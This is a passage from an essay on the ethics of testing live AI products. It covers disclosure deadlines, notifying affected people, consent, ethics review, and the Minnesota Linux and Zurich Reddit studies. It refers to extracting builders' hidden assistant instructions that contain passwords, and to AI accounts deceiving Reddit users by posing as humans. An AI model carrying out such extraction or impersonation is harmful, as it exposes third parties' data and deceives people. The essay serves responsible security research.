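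Outsiders could also ask Anthropic to accept the deadlines it sets for others. Anthropic could start by setting a date after which members of its private jailbreak programme may say publicly that a safeguard failed, even if the jailbreak stays secret.

### When the vendor is silent or disagrees

A deadline matters most when the vendor ignores the report, as Eurostar did at first. One of its executives later hinted at an accusation of blackmail. A tester can make that charge harder to sustain by stating the deadline in her first message, as Project Zero does, and by never mentioning money in connection with it. If she writes at the start that she publishes all findings after 60 days, the vendor can't easily present the deadline as a threat later.

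Security firms also plan for vendors that do not respond. Under AISLE's *CNA Disclosure Policy*, the firm tries another route, such as a national response team, if a vendor has not acknowledged a report within 14 days or given a substantive answer within 30. It records each attempt and publishes at the end of the normal disclosure period. Vendors could prevent some of these failures by giving testers a monitored contact address. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the new European standard ETSI EN 304 223 calls for organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear disclosure policy, although the standard is not itself law.

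If a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. This is fair because a vendor that considers a flaw harmless has little basis for demanding secrecy, and it encourages vendors to read reports carefully.

If a vendor dismisses a report, the tester no longer has a duty to wait for the vendor before publishing, but she still has duties to anyone the flaw exposes. Li showed that AI could identify some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, and Anthropic declined to withdraw them. That refusal gave Li good reason to publish the problem, but naming the scientists would still have hurt them.

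### Who else needs to hear

Builders should hear early if they can protect themselves. The letting agency can take the calendar password out of its instructions in five minutes, so there is no good reason to make it wait 60 days for the vendor's repair. But telling thousands of builders how the attack works would amount to publishing it. OpenAI's plan for serious flaws in shared software, which Zorz describes, gives each organisation only the information its job requires. A tester or vendor can do the same by telling builders to remove and change any passwords in their instructions, without explaining how someone might read them.

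Before publishing a paper about secrets in public files, researchers should send the addresses of the leaked files to the website that hosts them, because some readers will go looking for them. OpenAI's plan is to involve governments once the most affected organisations have had time to prepare. Involving governments makes sense for a flaw in software that much of the web relies on, but would be excessive for a language-tutoring app that leaks data.

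People whose private data leaked have the strongest claim to be told, because they may need to take steps only they can take, such as changing a password or warning a relative. Under European data protection law, the organisation responsible for the data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay, or make a public announcement if telling them individually would take disproportionate effort.

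### Twenty-three documents with no names

Suppose the doctoral student is testing whether one of her two accounts can reach the other's files. It can, and she proves it by opening a document she planted. But the list on her screen also contains 23 document numbers that aren't hers. She opens none of those documents, so she doesn't know whose they are. The vendor can match each number to a customer's email address in a few minutes.

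She reports the flaw that evening and sends the 23 numbers, the time and her account name. She asks the vendor to close the leak, search its logs for anyone else who used it, and tell the owners. Two days later the vendor closes the leak and thanks her, but says it will not write to the owners. It explains that she was the only person who saw the list and that she opened nothing, so a warning would frighten 23 people for no reason.

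The vendor is probably right if its logs cover the whole time the fault existed and show no other visitor. If the fault existed for five months and the vendor keeps logs for only 30 days, it doesn't know who else has read the documents, and the owners should be told now. They should not have to wait for her paper, because the waiting period is meant to give the vendor time to fix the fault, and it has already done that.

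The student can't warn the affected customers herself without opening the documents. If the vendor won't say how far back its logs go, she can take the matter to the data protection authority, which can order a company to notify people. She should keep the 23 numbers until then, because without them the authority would have nothing to ask about. When she publishes, she can name the product and give the dates of the fault, so that customers know to ask the vendor about their own files.

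The vendor can't always reach the victims directly. If the exposed documents include tenants' letters that a letting agency uploaded, the vendor has contact details only for the agency, so it has to tell the agency, which then has to tell the tenants. A small agency may never have written such a message, so the vendor should supply one for it to forward. The message should give the dates, the kind of document exposed and what the tenants should change.

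## Whether testing without everyone's consent can be justified

The 23 people whose document numbers appeared on the student's screen had not agreed to her test, and she couldn't have asked them, because she had no idea who they were. Most tests of live products could expose people like them. Defenders of such tests usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Flaws in live products harm people who cannot detect them.
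2. Some of those flaws show only in the live product.
3. If the tester doesn't find a flaw, somebody else will.
4. Precautions keep the harm from the test itself small.
5. The tester has no practicable way of asking everyone whom the test might expose.
6. So the test is permissible.

The conclusion follows from the five premises only with an added moral principle, roughly that people may expose others to a small risk without their consent if doing so prevents a much larger harm. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject that principle.

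### How well the premises hold up

Users often have no way of noticing a flaw. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, for example, examined an add-on that described itself as a calculator but contained code that gave its publisher control of the user's computer. Someone who installed it to do sums had no reason to inspect the code. This is a good reason for somebody to look for such flaws, but not necessarily an uninvited outsider, since the vendor can hire its own testers. Outsiders can reply that hired testers miss things, as McKinsey's reportedly did. That justifies outside testing, but outsiders can still ask the vendor for permission first.

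Some flaws in vendors' safeguards show only in the live product, which is why Ahmed and colleagues had to run their book experiments on commercial services. But testers can often study a real product without involving its users. The add-on researchers downloaded real add-ons from public registries, then ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys, so nobody lost anything if an add-on stole one. Even a tester who needs the live product therefore has to show that she also needs other people's data. Under USENIX Security's 2026 ethics guidelines, researchers should consider alternative methods even when these are harder to carry out.

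Two teams independently discovered the leak of OpenAI's model parameters at about the same time, which is the best support for the claim that somebody else will find the flaw. Other people had also stumbled on the ChatGPT behaviour that Nasr and colleagues reported. But the known rediscoverers in both cases were researchers or curious users. Nobody has shown that thieves found either flaw, so these cases are weak evidence of how soon a thief would have found them. Publication can also speed up attackers who would have needed another year, and it may embolden those who already knew about the flaw but were reluctant to use it.

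If other honest testers would have found the flaw anyway, the student's own test prevents less harm than she thinks. Because others may find the same flaw, USENIX says researchers should report it as soon as they find it. That is a good reason for her to report quickly, but it doesn't entitle her to collect more data.

Some precautions clearly work. Ibrahim and colleagues attacked invented customers on their own machines, so no stranger's conversation could leak. But testers judge their own precautions. CodeWall decided for itself what counted as the minimum access to McKinsey's database, and a builder can rely only on Wei and Xue's own account of how they store her instructions. A tester wants her study to go ahead, so she is a poor judge of whether it is safe enough. Outsiders can notice what she overlooked. *Agent Meltdowns* included an audit of its agents' outbound connections only after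 peer reviewers prompted it. The premise is therefore more believable when someone else can check the precaution. A vendor can confirm from its logs that a tester sent no more than 50 requests, but it can't confirm that she stored the replies securely.

Testers sometimes can't ask everyone for consent. The student, for example, can't know which tenant's message will appear until it does. But testers also say they "can't" ask when they mean that asking would be slow or might lead to a refusal. Many of the builders in Wei and Xue's survey would probably have refused.

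A tester who can't reach each person may be able to reach somebody who speaks for them. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom study prisoners or survivors of partner violence. Those researchers described asking non-profit organisations to approve their plans. The student could show her plan to a tenants' association. The association can't consent for each tenant, but it may raise an objection she hasn't thought of.

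### An expected-harm comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the student plans to extract the hidden instructions of 20 builders' assistants. All the numbers here are invented. Passwords in builders' instructions protect the records of 1,000 people, and a criminal who discovers the flaw will take all the records. Without her test, there is a 50% chance that a criminal discovers it within a year. If she reports the flaw and somebody fixes it quickly, that chance falls to 10%, but there is a further 5% chance that a criminal adapts the attack in her paper to get round the fix. If nobody fixes it, the chance of independent discovery stays at 50%, and there is a further 20% chance that a criminal uses the attack in her paper. The material she extracts could expose 300 of the 1,000 people, and there is a 1% chance that a thief steals it from her.

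The table shows the number of people whose records a thief would take, on average.

| Source of harm | No test | Test, then a fix | Test, but no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal finds the flaw independently | 50% × 1,000 = 500 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | 50% × 1,000 = 500 |
| A criminal learns of it from the paper | 0 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 20% × 1,000 = 200 |
| A thief steals the student's files | 0 | 1% × 300 = 3 | 1% × 300 = 3 |
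| Total | 500 | 153 | 703 |

With a fix, the test spares 347 people. Without one, it harms 203 more than doing nothing would.

The student's carefulness, which testers' ethics statements tend to emphasize, hardly affects the result. Even if she had underestimated the danger from her own files a hundredfold, the test followed by a fix would still be better than no test, by 450 to 500. The result depends on whether her report leads to a fix. With these numbers, the chance of a fix has to be at least 37% for the test to do more good than harm. The argument therefore depends most on the assumption that a fix will follow, which is not among its five premises.

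That assumption is doubtful for hidden instructions, since *Just Ask* concludes that vendors can't keep them secret. But builders can remove their passwords, which would protect the 1,000 people just as well. The student should therefore find out before the test whether the vendor would pass a warning on to builders. If it wouldn't, she needs another way to reach them or a different study.

The chance that criminals would have found the flaw anyway also matters. If it were 5% instead of 50%, doing nothing would harm 50 people on average, while testing and then fixing the flaw would harm about 63, mostly because of the paper. She could reduce that number by withholding the wording of the attack.

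The totals don't show who bears the harm. If the 300 people exposed by her files are among the 1,000 whom the flaw already endangers, a test that leads to a fix lowers their individual risk from 50% to 16%, and most of them would probably agree to it if she could ask. If they are other people, they take on a risk and get nothing in return. The people whose employment records CodeWall reached at BCG may have been in that position, because they were neither the firm's customers nor its staff.

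The totals also don't show whether anyone was wronged. Suppose the student reads Carys Beynon's message about dialysis, tells nobody and deletes it. The comparison records no harm, but Beynon might reasonably feel that a stranger had no business reading it. The USENIX guidelines ask authors to consider violations of rights, including the right to privacy, as negative outcomes even where there is no tangible harm.

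### Outcomes, duties and rights

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether acting without someone's consent is wrong if nobody ends up worse off. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) applies that debate to computer security. In the original trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an operator can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, generally divert it. Deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rights, may refuse because the one person has a right not to be killed.

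Kohno and colleagues invented several cases, one of which resembles a test that extracts data. A company uses an AI system to match applicants with jobs, and many people suspect the system of racial and gender bias. Thieves steal the system and every past application and post them online. Many applicants ask everyone to delete the data, and the public copies disappear, but a research group has kept a copy. The researchers could use it to test whether the system is biased and propose a remedy. They would publish nothing that identifies an applicant, but they would have to keep the data in case the company disputed their results.

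An ethics based on outcomes favors studying the applicants' stolen data, because the theft has already happened and far more people stand to gain from fairer hiring than would be upset by the research. An ethics based on duties and rights opposes it, because the applicants have asked for deletion and the researchers would be using them solely as a means of helping others. Asking the applicants for permission wouldn't solve the problem, since the researchers would have to search the stolen data for contact details.

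Kohno and colleagues designed the case to produce this conflict by giving the researchers only two options, leaving little uncertainty about the consequences, and treating rights as absolute. They acknowledge that real cases have more options, and that many philosophers allow a more pressing duty to override a lesser one.

The student's test shows how much those extra options matter. If she could only attack the letting agency's assistant or do nothing, she would face a similar dilemma. The attack might be right judged by its outcomes, if the agency and other builders then removed their passwords, but it looks wrong judged by rights, because the agency never agreed to let her read its work. Under one modern theory of duty, people should act only in ways that nobody could reasonably reject. The agency could reasonably reject her attack, because she could build and attack her own assistant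 instead. That would answer her question about the platform without exposing anybody's password, so it is also the better choice judged by outcomes.

A survey of real builders' mistakes is a harder case, because the student can't reproduce those mistakes with an assistant of her own. Some consequentialists judge the general practice as well as the single test, which helps here. In the invented example, one student's files put three people at risk on average. If a hundred students ran the same survey, they would put an average of 300 people at risk, yet the platform needs only one good report. A practice can look harmless to each tester who considers only her own study and still be hard to defend as a rule for everyone.

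The most plausible position is probably that people's rights over their data are strong but not absolute. On that view, a tester may risk briefly seeing a stranger's record if she has no other way to find a leak that endangers thousands of people, provided she stops as soon as she sees the record. She may not read ten more records to make her paper more convincing, because that benefit is too small to outweigh anyone's privacy. Someone who treats privacy as absolute will reject even the brief look, whatever the benefits.

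Kohno and colleagues warn against choosing a course of action first and then looking for a theory that permits it. This is easy to do when two respectable theories disagree. A tester can check her reasoning by asking whether she would accept it if a rival firm used it to justify testing her employer's product.

### Flawed patches and false Redditors

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to propose changes, known as patches, to Linux, the free operating system on which much of the internet runs. Some of the patches contained deliberate flaws, because the researchers wanted to know whether the developers who review patches would notice. They sent five patches from two false accounts, according to a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

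The experiment had much in common with red-teaming. The researchers attacked a real process to expose a weakness that criminals could use, and the Linux reviewers couldn't have behaved normally if they had known about the test in advance. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, none of the flawed code reached the main version of Linux.

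When the experiment became widely known in April 2021, a senior Linux developer banned the whole university from contributing. Although the experiment had involved only five patches, the project's advisory board then had to check the university's 435 earlier contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The university apologised for the "concerns and extra work" that the "inappropriately designed" project had caused (University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering*, 2021). The researchers' precautions may have kept the flaws out of Linux, but the researchers had not accounted for the reviewers' time and trust. David A. Wheeler, whom Engelhardt (2021) quotes on a security mailing list, objected that the researchers were experimenting on people without their prior consent.

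The other experiment tested how persuasive AI could be on the discussion site Reddit. For several months up to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers' accounts posed as human users, and one claimed to be a rape survivor. For some comments, another AI model first guessed details such as the reader's age and politics from their earlier posts. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only afterwards. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

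Like both experiments, a careful test of a live AI product could affect people who haven't agreed to it, takes place on a service that others rely on, and is run by researchers who judge their own precautions and may get a publication out of it. If lack of consent were enough to make the experiments wrong, most outside testing of AI products would be wrong too.

Deception better explains what was wrong with the Linux and Reddit studies. The Linux reviewers spent time on patches from people who didn't exist, and the Reddit users replied to invented life stories. A tester who tells a chatbot a false story deceives only software, so nobody's time is wasted and nobody's trust is betrayed. That changes if a person reads the story. If the student persuades the letting agency's AI assistant to book a viewing for an invented tenant, an employee may travel across town for an appointment that nobody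 attends.

The researchers in both cases could also have obtained some consent. A senior Linux developer could have approved the plan, kept the date of the test from the reviewers and stopped any flawed patch the reviewers missed. The Zurich team could have recruited volunteers to debate with people or AI models, and told them afterwards which was which. Volunteers may behave differently from ordinary Reddit users, so the results would have been less realistic, but that loss is small compared with the harm of lying to strangers about rape.

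A product test can be worse than the Linux experiment in one respect, because a tester may read a stranger's conversation. This deceives no one, but it intrudes much further than the experiment, which revealed nobody's private information. Large surveys of assistants made by builders are also closer to the Linux case than a test of the vendor's own product is, because the builders are often individuals, they don't know about the study, and some have written instructions to keep people like the researchers out.

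### Who checks the tester's judgement

Universities rely on ethics boards to restrain researchers who are too sure of their own precautions. The Minnesota researchers asked their board about the Linux study only during peer review, after the experiment was over. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the board decided the study did not involve human subjects. That decision is hard to justify, since people had read and answered the patches. But a board may see only software when researchers describe their target as a review process, and researchers testing a chatbot can even more easily leave people out of the description.

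Unlike the other board, Zurich's ethics committee recognised that the study it reviewed involved people. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding, so it had no power to protect the participants.

Boards also depend on what applicants tell them. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that some authors gave their board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Other researchers said they had no board to ask, or waited months for an answer. Commercial testers, such as CodeWall, and hobbyists looking for bounties usually don't have to ask a board. A vendor could fill part of that gap by requiring a short risk plan from anyone who wants permission for an unusual test.

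Security conferences have tried to catch ethical problems that review boards miss. IEEE S&P (2021), which had accepted the Linux paper before its authors withdrew it, responded with plans to deal with ethical concerns more generally. Several leading conferences now have research ethics committees, which examine papers that reviewers flag.

USENIX went further for its 2026 conference. Every paper needs an appendix that identifies everyone the research may affect, the possible harms and the reasons for going ahead. Approval by an ethics board is not enough under the guidelines. For live services, including programming interfaces to AI models, USENIX tells researchers to scale experiments down and explain any remaining risk. Researchers also cannot justify a method just because an earlier paper used it, so citing Wei and Xue's 10,000 assistants as a precedent would not justify extracting 20,000.

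The guidelines also say that it is unethical to foresee a harm, run the experiment anyway and then advise future researchers to avoid it, and that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research. These are good rules, and several would probably have stopped the Linux study if the researchers had applied them before sending the first patch.

Conference reviewers, however, see a paper only after the work is finished. The chairs of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, found the same problem when they tried ethics reviews in 2021. Their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* concludes that a programme committee is not the best group to do these reviews, and that they should, as far as possible, happen before researchers submit a paper. Rejecting a paper may discourage the next team, but it can't undo a tenant's loss of privacy. It may not even prevent publication.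 *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports an interviewee's account of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

### Do ethics statements change what researchers do?

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, before any of the four required an ethics section. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Most of those 839 contained proofs, system designs or other work that exposed no particular person or product, so leaving out that discussion was often reasonable. Only 159 of the 1,154 papers discussed the balance between risks and benefits.

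The presence or absence of a good ethics statement doesn't prove whether the research was careful. One interviewee who had reviewed papers said that reviewers can't tell whether authors behaved ethically, only whether they addressed ethics in the write-up. Published papers also omit the best evidence of restraint, which is the studies that researchers decided not to run. Several interviewees said they had abandoned ideas because they couldn't find an ethical way to carry them out. One had changed a network study because older equipment might have crashed. The interviewees made these decisions before the experiments, but they don't attribute them to a conference's demand for a statement.

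Hantke and colleagues studied the requirement to write an ethics section by interviewing 20 security researchers, mostly after USENIX had made such sections compulsory in 2025. More than half said that writing one helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for that conference than for any other, and now uses those reflections as a starting point for new papers. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, and a copied section may still satisfy a chair who checks only that it exists.

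Neither study can show how common each reaction is. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The studies also didn't compare experiments designed before and after the rule. The evidence suggests that compulsory statements make some researchers think harder while others treat them as paperwork, but it doesn't show that the statements have prevented any harmful test.

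Compulsory statements could still be worthwhile if they reach researchers who would not otherwise have thought about ethics. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) also suggests lack of awareness as a reason for thin discussions of ethics. An author who has to list everyone her test could affect may notice the tenants for the first time, though it would help them more if she noticed before the test.

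Advice at the planning stage is therefore the most promising change, but researchers have to seek it. Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wished they could consult an ethics committee early. Senior researchers said the committees lack the time, and two recalled a service for such questions that had closed because few people used it. Those who most needed the service may have been the least likely to use it, since a researcher who sees no ethical problem in her study has no reason to ask for advice.

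Some researchers have proposed registering security studies before they begin, as medical researchers do with drug trials. The student could do something similar even if no conference requires it. Before her first query, she could send her supervisor and a colleague outside the project a dated page listing whom the test might expose, how many requests she will make, what would make her stop and who could fix the flaw. If she sends 5,000 requests instead of the planned 50, her colleague can ask why.
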